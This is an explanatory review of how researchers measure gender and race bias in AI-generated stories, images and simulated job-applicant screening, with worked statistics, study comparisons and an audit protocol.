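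The researchers inferred gender from the character's name, because a pronoun in a long story may refer to someone else and some stories were in the first person. Their name classifier was right in 98.77% of 3,000 stories they labelled by hand. They then compared each model's share of men with American workforce statistics and with a 2003 study in which people rated how masculine or feminine each occupation seemed.

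Women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only 5. To summarise the level, the researchers calculated

average deviation = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ (model's share of men in job *i* − benchmark's share of men in job *i*),

where *N* is the number of jobs. All ten models came out negative against both benchmarks, so they wrote fewer men than either would predict. Against the workforce, the deviation ran from −0.14 for Gemma 2 2B to −0.29 for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, or 14 to 29 percentage points. Opposite errors cancel in this average. A model with 30 points too many male engineers and 30 points too few male nurses would score zero on those two jobs.

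For the ranking, they used Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of occupations (106 jobs make 5,565 pairs) and check whether two lists agree on which job in the pair is more male. If the lists agree on *C* pairs and disagree on *D*, then

*τ* = (*C* − *D*) ÷ (*C* + *D*).

*τ* is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders, and about 0 for unrelated orders. A *τ* of 0.6 means the two lists put 80% of pairs in the same order.

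| Model | *τ* with workforce | *τ* with stereotype ratings | Average deviation from workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.62 | 0.72 | −0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.57 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.34 | 0.46 | −0.18 |

All ten rankings were closer to the stereotype ratings than to the workforce. This suggests a stronger link to stereotypes, but the ten models come from only three companies and the difference is sometimes tiny. GPT-4o's ranking matches the ratings on about 78% of pairs and the workforce on about 77%. The workforce list is also coarser, since it can't rank "writer" against "author" when both share one official figure. The safer conclusion is that the models' rankings resemble both benchmarks, even though their level is far from either.

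The researchers also tested GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that predates today's heavy use of preference training. Men were the main characters in 82% of its stories. They suggest that post-training caused the reversal. This is plausible, but GPT-2 XL also differs from the newer models in size and training text. Studies that follow one model through its training, such as *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, are better suited to finding the cause.

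Counting main characters also doesn't show how a story portrays them. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) analysed 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models and found that stories for sons emphasised agency more, and warmth towards others less, than stories for daughters.

### How a model can write more women and keep the stereotype

The log-odds of a share *p*, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), show how the level can rise while the ranking stays the same. Because of how language models convert internal scores into probabilities, raising the score of "she" relative to "he" by a fixed amount adds that amount to the log-odds. If post-training adds 2 to the log-odds of "woman" in every job, it multiplies the odds in each job by e², or about 7.39.

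| Women before | Odds before | Odds after | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.39 | 28% |
| 50% | 1 | 7.39 | 88% |
| 90% | 9 | 66.5 | 98.5% |

The average share of women rises by 23 points, which is within the range of deviations that Chen, Zhan and colleagues found. Women now make up at least 80% of workers in two jobs, up from one, and men no longer reach 80% in any job. But the jobs stay in the same order, so *τ* between the two rankings is 1. The odds that a worker is a woman are still 171 times as high in the most female job as in the most male job.

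The increase is largest in the middle of the range, at 38 points, versus 23 for the most male job and 8.5 for the most female. A test limited to strongly male and strongly female jobs can therefore miss much of a shift. Real post-training is less uniform than this example. In OLMo, women's share rose much more in science than in construction, which changed the ranking as well as the level.

### Why the studies disagree

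The choice of summary can hide either kind of bias. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, had 22 models continue sentences such as "My friend is a doctor" for 80 jobs, half male-dominated and half female-dominated. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote "she" 72% of the time, "he" 26% and "they" 2%. Llama 4 and two older open models, Vicuna and Zephyr, also leaned towards "she", while Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen 3 and Mistral were fairly balanced. The researchers call the lean towards "she" overcorrection. But these shares are pooled across all the jobs, so a model that wrote "he" for all forty male-dominated jobs and "she" for all the others would look perfectly balanced.

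The index also includes a score that works job by job and would catch such a model:

occupational fairness = 1 − average over prompts of Σ (share of pronoun group *g* − 1 ÷ *G*)²,

where *G* is the number of pronoun groups. This score can't show the direction of a bias. Shan and colleagues leave "they" out of it, which leaves "he", "she" and eight newer pronouns such as "xe". With these ten groups, a model that always writes "she" scores 0.1, and so does one that always writes "he". An even split between the two scores only 0.6, because the formula's target gives a tenth to each group and no model used the newer pronouns unprompted.

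The task matters at least as much. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested seven models on three short tests of gender and occupation and three realistic writing tasks: bedtime stories, user personas and English exercises. The model that looked least biased on the short tests was no more likely than a randomly chosen model to be the least biased on the writing tasks.

Gemma 2 9B produced very different results on two tests. In OccuGender, its instruction-tuned version gave women 10.7% of the probability in male-dominated jobs when it only had to supply a pronoun. In the stories that Chen, Zhan and colleagues collected, men's share of the model's characters averaged 28 percentage points below their share of the workforce. The choice of jobs explains part of this gap, since OccuGender's male-dominated list contains only jobs where men would probably still outnumber women after a large shift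 toward women. The story prompt also required a full name, which usually forces a choice of gender, while a model completing a sentence can write "they".

Recent models write many women into professions, but the gender skew can reverse when the characters are animals. In *Neutrality Bites* (2026), GPT-5.1 made an animal protagonist masculine in 65.2% of stories, while people completing similar stories did so in 39.8%. Across six models, only 2.2% of 23,800 animal stories had a feminine character.

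The language of the prompt can also change whether a model appears to lean female or male. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, gave DeepSeek V4 Flash matching prompts in English and Chinese. Women were 68.4% of the characters in English and 43.2% in Chinese.

Model age explains some of the remaining disagreement. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, which came between GPT-2 XL and the models of 2024, wrote 172 women in 360 stories about workers, or 48%. It still followed the usual stereotypes, and 90% of its nurses were women. Newer models do not steadily become more even across jobs. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) reports, for each of twelve models, the total difference between the occupations given to men and to women. GPT-5 nano scored 54, the same as the much older GPT-4, while Mistral-medium had the widest gap at 90. Model age seems to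 have affected the overall share of women more than the sorting of men and women into different jobs.

### One gender per job in recent models

Zheng and colleagues also asked six models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3, to create an American chief executive character 30 times each. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women. Women are 33.0% of US chief executives and 49.8% of the population, so every model far exceeded both shares.

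For each combination of six jobs and twelve countries, the same study measured how far each model's gender split was from the population's, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the population is half women, a model that always writes the same gender for a job scores 0.31. GPT-5.6 averaged 0.29, so in most combinations it must have written nearly all its characters as one gender. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest average, 0.12, which is about what an 87–13 split would give for a population that is half women. The divergence does not show which gender was in the majority.

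van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, found the same pattern in 1.5 million short profiles of workers in 41 American occupations. In a typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every profile the same gender, and GPT-4 gave 99% of them the same one. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority was the opposite of the real one, and 20 of those reversals were towards women. Women are 23% of American chefs but made up 59% to 100% of the chefs these models invented.

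To separate level from ranking, the researchers fitted a curve relating the share of women in the profiles to their share in the workforce. They measured the model's deviation at the median occupation and the curve's steepness, which shows whether the model exaggerates existing differences between jobs. The deviation at the median can be misleading. Gemini 2.5 generated 7.6 points too few women by that measure, although it reversed more occupations than any other model and made 85% of its software developers women, compared with 20% in the workforce.

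### Race in stories and profiles

Stories seldom state a character's race. Zheng and colleagues used a program that counted only explicit statements of race and could not infer it from names or cultural cues. With ordinary prompts, a typical set of 30 texts contained no usable statement of race, and no set had more than nine. Names and settings can still imply race. In *Insidious by Design* (2026), four models completed stories about characters with Black African names and repeatedly placed the characters in townships or on the edges of cities. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026) cites earlier work in which stories with no stated identities often left out minority groups or gave them subordinate roles.

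Researchers can count race in generated text by making it a required field, as van der Linden and colleagues did. Compared with workforce statistics, the four models they tested underrepresented White workers by an average of 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, and overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 and Asian workers by 12. Some occupations had almost no racial variety. For example, 99.9% of Gemini's housekeepers were Hispanic.

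Much of the White shortfall may arise because the official statistics count most Hispanic workers as White too, while the models gave more than 99% of profiles a single label. That can't explain the Black shortfall, which is also more serious relative to the group's size because the models generated almost no Black workers in many occupations. GPT-4's exceptions included security guards and bus drivers. Requiring a demographic field may also change what the model writes. When Zheng and colleagues randomly varied whether prompts requested zero, one or several demographic details, the mix of characters changed by an amount that depended on the model and the attribute.

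### A protocol for measuring text

1. **Choose the task and the jobs.** Use the kind of text the product will generate, and include jobs from the middle of the gender range as well as the extremes.

2. **Set the sample size by the claim.** The 95% margin of error for a share *p* in *n* texts is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). Near 50%, that is ±31 points for 10 texts, ±18 for 30, ±11 for 75 and ±5 for 400. Reliably distinguishing a model at 50% from one at 60% in a single job takes nearly 400 texts from each. An average over a hundred jobs needs far fewer texts per job. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* reports that women were 6 of 10 civil engineers in stories set in Germany and none of 10 in India, but it picked out this contrast as the strongest of many, so it needs a larger repeat.

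3. **Repeat the test in more than one way.** Start a fresh session for every text. Use several wordings, each with every job, since a thousand runs of one prompt reveal nothing about the others. Run the whole test again on another day, and report the spread along with the model version and sampling settings.

4. **Report the level.** Give the average deviation from the chosen target both with and without its sign, so that opposite errors can't cancel unseen. State separately how many texts gave no gender or race.

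5. **Report the ranking.** Give *τ* against the workforce, against stereotype ratings and, after a correction, against the same model before it. When nearly every character in a job is a woman, small samples can't order the jobs. With 75 stories, true shares of 98.5% and 99.5% will often both produce 74 or 75 women. Larger samples help, as do word probabilities where the model provides them. To calculate log-odds from counts that include zero, add half a text to each side: ln((women + 0.5) ÷ (men + 0.5)).

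6. **Read the two results together.** If the share of women has moved to the target but *τ* with the uncorrected model is still close to 1, the ranking still carries a residual association.

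## Measuring the link in generated images

A generated story usually indicates a character's gender with a name or a pronoun, but a generated picture shows only a face, a body and clothes. A person or a program has to judge what gender and race these suggest, and that judgment can change a result by tens of percentage points.

In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues found that plain job prompts to DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion produced images that reflected old stereotypes rather than today's workforce. The same year, Luccioni and colleagues found that men and White people dominated generated images of 150 occupations. The models they tested are long out of date, but most audits still use the same basic procedure.

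### From a neutral prompt to a percentage

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested five open models on 575 occupations from US labour statistics. Their method has most of the safeguards that smaller audits leave out:

1. Write prompts that name the job but no gender, such as "a person working as a ship engineer". Vary the opening ("an individual", "someone", "a friend", "a colleague").
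2. Generate 40 images from each of the five wordings, or 200 per job.
3. Use a detection program to cut each person out of the picture. A labelling model that sees the whole scene might guess "man" from a garage in the background.
4. Ask the labelling model whether the person looks female, male or unclear.
5. Discard images with nobody in them, no clear gender, or both men and women. Drop a job for any model that has fewer than 100 usable images left.
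6. Divide the number of female images by the number of female and male images together.

About 94% of the occupation images survived the fifth step. An evaluator then compares each percentage with the chosen target.

Sampling error works as it does for text. With 100 images, the margin of error is about ±10 points near an even split and ±6 near 90%. With 20 images, it is ±22 near an even split. Measuring race takes larger samples than measuring gender because each group's share is smaller. If a group makes up 12% of the lawyers a model generates, its share in a sample of 100 images can range from about 6% to 18%.

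The usual formula for the margin of error fails when every image shows the same gender, because it gives a margin of zero. As a rule of thumb, if none of *n* images shows a man, the true share of men could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*, which is 3% for 100 images and 20% for 15.

### What a perceived label can show

A perceived label records how a generated person looks to a viewer. This is reasonable to measure because the person doesn't exist and has no real identity to get wrong. But most labelling schemes offer only "man" and "woman", so they can't show whether a model ever depicts non-binary people.

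Race labels are harder to compare between studies, which use from four to seven categories. Skin tone is a separate measurement. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, prompted two commercial generators with "a person" and three similar phrases, none of which mentioned a profession. Software labelled about 96% of the people in each generator's images as White, but skin was darker on average in the images from Gemini Flash 2.5 Image than in those from GPT Image 1.5. Make-up may explain some of the difference, because Gemini's images showed mostly women, often wearing blush, which makes skin measure as darker.

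Head counts also miss bias elsewhere in the image. In *Context Matters*, Luna, Wu and colleagues (2026) catalogue ways of measuring gender bias in images and point out that it can appear in the objects, the background and the composition. For example, a model could generate equal numbers of male and female doctors but show only the men in operating theatres.

Software does much of the labelling. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports that 18 of 36 studies used classifiers to identify people's demographic characteristics. Programs do worse on subtler questions, such as whether a picture is biased. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026), an automatic judge agreed with human annotators on that question 92.7% of the time for open models' images but only 69.5% for proprietary models' images.

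### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared four generations of Stable Diffusion: 1.5, 2.1, XL (SDXL) and 3 Medium. They picked ten historically male and ten historically female occupations and wrote five prompts for each, such as "a headshot of a judge". Each model generated 20 images per prompt, or 100 per occupation, for a total of 8,000 images across the four models. DeepFace, a face-analysis program, labelled each image "man" or "woman".

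| Model | Men in all images | Women's share minus workforce share, male jobs | Women's share minus workforce share, female jobs | Average distance from 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | −13.1 points | −41.1 | 28.9 |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | −15.4 | −39.8 | 31.5 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | −16.5 | −45.9 | 32.5 |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | −14.8 | −26.0 | 29.1 |

In every model's images, 97% to 100% of programmers were male, although 22% of American programmers are women. The range was the same for construction workers, 96% to 97% for engineers, and 94% to 100% for firefighters. The images differed most from the actual workforce in jobs held mostly by women. Women are 82% of American social workers but about 20% of those generated by versions 2.1 and SDXL.

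In the generated images, women fell below their share of the workforce in almost every profession. The exceptions were pilots in the three older models and mechanics in some models. Women are 9% of American pilots, but they made up 12% to 20% of the pilots in the older models' images. In Version 3 Medium's images, they made up 2%.

The newest version is no fairer than version 1.5 if the target is equal numbers of men and women, since both are off by an average of about 29 points from 50–50. It is clearly better at matching the actual share of women in each job, but the whole improvement comes from jobs such as teaching and social work, where its images show more women. Women are still only about 5% of its images of historically male jobs, so the gap between historically male and historically female jobs has widened.

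These comparisons can't identify which change in the models was responsible. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) notes of its audit of 27 generators that a new release usually changes the training data, tuning, filtering and architecture all at once.

Gupta and Brown also report that prompt wording affects newer versions more. For each job, they took the standard deviation of the male share across the five prompts, and the average rose from 9.6 points in version 1.5 to 13.3 in 3 Medium. But each prompt had only 20 images, so chance alone can produce a standard deviation of about 9 points if the true share of men is 80% for every wording. Chance differences are also larger near an even split, which may be why the historically female jobs, with their more mixed results, seemed more sensitive to wording.

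### Which cleaners?

Every gap in the table depends on matching a word in a prompt to an occupational category in the employment statistics. Gupta and Brown warn that "cleaner" matches two categories. Women are about 29% of janitors and building cleaners but about 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners. The paper uses a weighted average of 46%.

Between 8% and 20% of the cleaners the models drew were women. How much this underrepresents women depends on what "cleaner" means: the share is 9 to 21 points too low for janitors and 69 to 81 points too low for hotel housekeepers. "Scientist" is also ambiguous. The official category is 48% female, but it combines physicists (about 20%) with psychologists (about 75%). The models drew 1% to 18% women, which is far too few for scientists in general but, at the upper end, about right for physicists.

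An evaluator can avoid most of this by prompting for a job title that matches a single official category, and by choosing the category before looking at the pictures. An evaluator who wants to test the everyday word should report a range of gaps, one for each plausible baseline.

The country used for comparison also matters. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared five generators with German employment figures and, unlike earlier comparisons with American data, found no sign that the models exaggerated the real imbalance. The comparison is loose because the study had to fit 151 occupations into a few broad German sectors.

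### Were 40% of the nurses really men?

DeepFace labelled 40% of SDXL's nurses as men. Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, generated 500 portraits of nurses with SDXL, labelled them by eye, and found no men. Sufian, Distante and colleagues (2025), in *T2IBias*, had nine people label pictures from a later version of SDXL, and almost all of its nurses were women too.

Different prompts could explain part of this. Vandewiele and colleagues asked for portraits, while some of Gupta and Brown's prompts asked for a nurse "at work", where a mask or a turned head might hide the face. But Sufian and colleagues used "A photo of a nurse", which is also one of Gupta and Brown's five prompts. If that prompt produced no men, the other four would have to average 50% men to reach 40% overall.

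Labelling error is at least as likely. Gupta and Brown set DeepFace to return a label even when it found no face, and the only possible labels were "man" and "woman". One author checked 50 images by eye and agreed with 48 of the labels, but a random sample of 50 from 20 occupations would contain only two or three nurses.

The results for social workers support the same conclusion. DeepFace classified about 80% of SDXL's social workers as men. In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) aligned the faces in many SDXL portraits for each of 40 prompts and took the median colour of every pixel to produce one composite face per prompt. Only five of the 26 occupational composites looked female, but the social worker was one of them, and a median face should look female only if most of the originals do.

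The study's figures for historically female jobs therefore probably overstate the number of men, perhaps by a lot. The results for male-dominated jobs are more reliable, because people who label images by eye get similar results. Vandewiele and colleagues counted 97% men among SDXL's surgeons and 93% among its cardiologists.

Measured trends between model generations can also be misleading if newer pictures are easier or harder for the software to read. For example, Alvero and colleagues found that faces in successive Midjourney releases became less unrealistically attractive according to automated scores, but more so according to human raters.

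An audit of this kind can fix this problem by hand-labeling a random sample from each profession and each model, rather than one sample from the whole collection. Fifty images from every suspicious combination of profession and model would have been enough to answer the question about nurses.

### Race by profession

Labels for race also differ between studies. DeepFace classed 60.7% of the people in SDXL's pictures as White, while Sufian and colleagues' annotators put the figure between 76% and 95%, depending on the job. The two studies used different occupations and versions of SDXL, so some of the difference may come from the pictures rather than the labelling.

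Sufian and colleagues examined 100 images for each combination of ten professions and five open models. Nine annotators from several racial backgrounds labeled the images separately, and the majority label counted. All 100 of FLUX.1-dev's chief executives were White. Kandinsky 3.0 drew mostly White people in nearly every job, but 75% of its caregivers were Black. Stable Diffusion 3.5 had the widest racial mix, and 27% of its lawyers were Black.

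In images from Qwen-Image, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, 95% to 99% of people were East Asian in every profession except politician, where 98% were White. A mostly East Asian default might suit a user in Shanghai better than one in Chicago, but no single country's workforce would explain why politicians were the only group drawn as mostly White.

The language of the prompt can sharply change the racial makeup of generated images. When Klassert and colleagues generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 68% of the faces were White with English prompts and 97% with German ones. DALL-E 3 was the only one of the five models that produced less than 50% White faces in both languages. A German prompt may reasonably suggest a German setting, so part of the change could be a response to context.

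Skin tone also followed social status in the composites from Ding and colleagues. White-collar workers had lighter skin, and people such as "a felon" or "a refugee" had darker skin. A composite can show the typical face but not how often the model's pictures differ from it.

### How wording changes the people

An adjective that seems to describe only the style of a picture can change who appears in it. Vandewiele and colleagues used six open models to generate portraits of five hospital professions, either with no adjective or with "corporate", "neutral", "aesthetic" or "beautiful" before the word "portrait". In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, paramedics were 94% male in "corporate" portraits and 21% in "beautiful" ones. Among FLUX.1-dev's surgeons, the male share fell from 67% to 5%. The adjective made little difference in Qwen-Image, where all the surgeons were men whichever one was used. No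 adjective produced a male nurse in any of the six models.

Replacing a job title with a description can also change the gender of the person pictured. Kamali and colleagues gave Midjourney 67 occupations twice, once by name and once as a description, and got one picture each time. Men appeared in 82.1% of the pictures when the prompt named the job and 65.7% when it described the role. The person's gender changed for 15 occupations, and in 13 of those it changed from a man to a woman. But a description can also fit a different job. Their description of a doctor, "someone who helps people in hospital", fits a nurse just as well.

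The word used for the person can also affect the gender shown in the image. In Balestri's test, GPT Image 1.5 drew men for 99.2% of the "human being" prompts but women for 72.5% of the "someone" prompts. Girrbach and colleagues found no large effect of this kind in their five open models, so wording that is neutral in one system may not be neutral in another. In German, the job title may not be neutral either. "Buchhalter" (accountant) is grammatically masculine, and similar prompts produced over 80% male faces in two of the models that Klassert and colleagues tested.

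### Models that draw mostly women

Some generators reverse the usual stereotype. The clearest commercial example is in *T2I-BiasBench* (Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues, 2026), which compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with three open models. For the prompt "A doctor performing surgery in a hospital", all the doctors Gemini generated were women, while 91% of those generated by the open model Koala Lightning were men.

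Gemini's result comes from 15 pictures and a single prompt, so the true share of women could be as low as about 80%. That would still be far above both an even split and the 22% of American surgeons who are women. Nobody outside Google has measured the same model before and after a correction, so the paper's claim that this is overcorrection has not been confirmed. The cause may have little to do with doctors, since Balestri found that Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew women 93.7% of the time when the prompt mentioned no profession.

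The scores in *T2I-BiasBench* are less reliable than its counts. Its "bias amplification" score adds up how far each label's share is from an equal share, and does not compare the images with the training data. Jaiswal and colleagues give Gemini's doctors a score of 0.00 and conclude that the model reinforces no stereotype, but by their own formula a set with only one gender should get the maximum, 1.33. Stable Diffusion 1.5 received the best overall score for doctors largely because surgical masks and gowns hid the person's gender in 42% of its images. Jaiswal and colleagues recognise that this hides gender rather than balancing it, but still recommend prompting for protective clothing to reduce bias.

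Open models can also generate mostly women for some jobs, as FLUX.1-dev did. In the hospital portraits, women were 77% of its surgeons, 83% of its hospital directors and 91% of its paramedics, averaged over the five wordings. But men were 73% of its cardiologists, and in Sufian and colleagues' pictures only 3% of its chief executives were women. Whether an evaluator judged the model to favor women or men would depend on which of these jobs they tested.

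An even overall split between men and women can hide the same kind of sorting by job. DALL-E 3 drew men and women about equally often across the 151 occupations that Klassert and colleagues tested, but the split within each job was still about 20 points from even on average. In a small trial by Gupta and Brown, with 20 pictures per job, GPT-image-1 drew men in 80% of the programmer pictures and 35% of the nurse pictures. Commercial services may rewrite a prompt before the image model receives it, so audits like these test the whole service and not the image model alone.

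### Why text and image models may lean in opposite directions

Recent language models tend to overrepresent women in professions, while most of the open image models above underrepresent them. FLUX.1-dev and Gemini weaken this contrast but don't eliminate it. Part of the contrast arises because the text studies mostly tested recent commercial assistants, while the image studies mostly tested open models, some of them several years old. Gender-classification software that mistakes women for men would also widen the measured gap.

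Training data probably contributes to the strong male default that image models start out with. Balestri cites work by Guilbeault and colleagues (2024), who found stronger gender bias in online images than in the accompanying text on Google, Wikipedia and IMDb. Captions that mention gender only when it is unexpected probably contribute too. But these patterns in the data can't explain the reversal in text models, which in OLMo came only with post-training.

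Post-training is the more likely explanation for the contrast, though for image models this is conjecture. Developers of image models also train on people's preferences, but largely to make pictures more attractive and closer to the prompt. There is no obvious reason why this would make a model draw more female engineers. It might produce a female lean by accident, since the word "beautiful" shifted several models strongly towards women, and this could have happened to FLUX.1-dev. No study here has tested the idea.

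A company's general policy does not seem enough to explain the pattern. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 mostly invented female chief executives, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 70.6% of its pictures of unspecified people. The two tests used different prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would compare one image model before and after preference training, using the same job prompts for both versions and having people label the images.

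## Testing how models treat job applicants

A model that makes most of its fictional chief executives female won't necessarily favor women when it screens job applications. In a story, the model has to choose the character's gender, but an application already signals gender, usually through a name, and the model has to evaluate the applicant. The natural goal in screening is identical treatment. The standard test is the paired audit, in which researchers submit two applications that are identical except for a sign of race or gender and compare the decisions. Social scientists developed this method to study human employers, and their results provide a baseline for comparison with models.

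### Fictitious applicants and human employers

For their field experiment *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They usually sent each employer two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records, asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome that many people did not read as Black. Researchers later looked up the experiment's names in word vectors.

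Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. An extra year of experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 points, so a White name helped as much as about eight more years of work. Employers treated the two groups alike in 88% of the ads, mostly by calling nobody back. They favoured White applicants in 8.4% of the ads and Black applicants in 3.5%.

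In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) repeated the exercise with more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of this gap. On average, employers contacted men and women at almost exactly the same rate, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

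These experiments measure callbacks, not job offers or pay, and a name may suggest social class as well as race. They also can't use identical applications, because an employer who received the same résumé twice would notice. The researchers instead vary the details and rely on random assignment to even out the differences. A model given each application in a fresh session has no record of the others, so an auditor can change only the name.

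### From pairs of answers to a gap

Gao and colleagues adapted this design for fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 American ads for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a Black-coded name and the other a White-coded name, drawn from the lists in the two field experiments. The researchers told each model to act as an HR manager, showed it one candidate at a time, and had it answer "yes" or "no" to whether that person should get a phone interview. For thirteen of the models, they also compared men with women of the same race, in 48,048 pairs.

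If both candidates in a pair get the same answer, the pair doesn't affect the gap. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the White-coded candidate gets a yes, and *c* the number in which only the Black-coded candidate does. Then

gap = (*b* − *c*) ÷ number of pairs.

For GPT-3.5-turbo, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443, so the gap was (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White-coded names.

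McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance. If the model had no overall preference, the 1,396 split pairs would behave like coin tosses, with about 698 going each way. The test statistic is

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = 509² ÷ 1,396 = 185.6.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so it can't plausibly produce 185.6. The 95% margin of error for the gap is roughly 1.96 × √(*b* + *c*) ÷ the number of pairs, or ±0.30 points here. Pairs that share a job ad are not fully independent, but Gao and colleagues allowed for that and got nearly the same interval, 1.82 to 2.43 points.

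By the same arithmetic, an auditor needs about 7.85 × *q* ÷ *d*² pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap *d* when a share *q* of pairs split. If 6% of pairs split, detecting a gap of two percentage points takes about 1,200 pairs, and detecting a gap of half a point takes nearly 19,000. An audit of 200 pairs that finds no bias therefore does not rule out a gap as large as the one among human employers.

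### Fourteen models compared

In this table, a positive gap means the model favoured White-coded names or men, and a negative gap means it favoured Black-coded names or women. The middle column gives the share of Black–White pairs in which the two candidates got different answers.

| Model | Race gap (points) | Pairs with different answers | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
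| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 7.4% | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.16 | 3.7% | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | 8.1% | −0.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.40 | 6.9% | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | 2.3% | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | 4.1% | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 | 9.2% | −2.12 |
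| Qwen 3.5 397B | −1.04 | 5.6% | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023, favoured White-coded names or men. The race gaps from −0.14 to −0.35 could be due to chance, and those of Gemini and Grok were not significant after a correction for testing fourteen models at once. That leaves seven models with a clear preference for Black-coded names. Ten of the twelve later models in the gender test favoured women, although Gemma's preference was too small to remain significant after the same correction. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap by race or gender.

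Gao and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap as larger than that of human employers, which they give as 1.6 points. But Kline and colleagues, who measured the employers' gap, report a headline figure of 2.1 points, which is about the same as the model's.

Most of these gaps barely affect the impact ratio, which New York's audit rules require. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, including roughly 92% of those with White-coded names and 90% of those with Black-coded names, for an impact ratio of 0.98. Claude 3 Haiku is the exception. It accepted only 25% of candidates, and its 5.8-point gap means it accepted about 28% of women and 22% of men. The impact ratio for men is 0.79, just under the four-fifths threshold in the federal guidelines.

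A gap near zero doesn't mean that a model treats each applicant the same regardless of name. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 7.4% of the race pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo's 5.8%, but 871 of those answers favoured the White-coded name and 904 the Black-coded one. An employer using it would not disadvantage either race overall, but the applicants in those 7.4% of pairs would get different outcomes despite having the same qualifications.

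Some of those splits may be noise, because a commercial service can return different answers to the same request even at temperature zero. Others may be reactions to particular names. In *Fragile preferences*, Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, although both names signal the same race and gender. An auditor can separate these explanations by submitting the same application twice, and then two applications with different names from the same group. If those pairs split as often as the Black–White pairs do, race does not explain the splits.

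### Did post-training reverse the gap?

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' post-training first pushed models past neutrality and then, as the methods matured, back towards it. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, with race gaps of +2.12 in 2023, −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14 in 2026. But the audit did not test the explanation, and some of the results are hard to reconcile with it. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, has the second-largest preference for Black-coded names. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B only a few months apart, yet one has a gap of 3.01 points and the other has no clear gap.

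The paper also argues that a common mechanism shifted racial and gender preferences together, on the grounds that models that favour Black-coded names tend to favour women. Across the thirteen models with figures for both, the correlation is only about 0.3, and it drops to about zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, has by far the largest preference for women but no clear racial preference.

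The start of the trend is the weakest part, since it rests on one model that has produced mixed results in other studies. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* points out that, of two earlier résumé studies using the same version of GPT-3.5, one found extensive racial and gender bias and the other found neither. Not every model from 2023 favoured White men, either. That year, in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 2.0 to make 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan or make a job offer. The model tended to favour women and non-White people when the prompt stated their gender and race.

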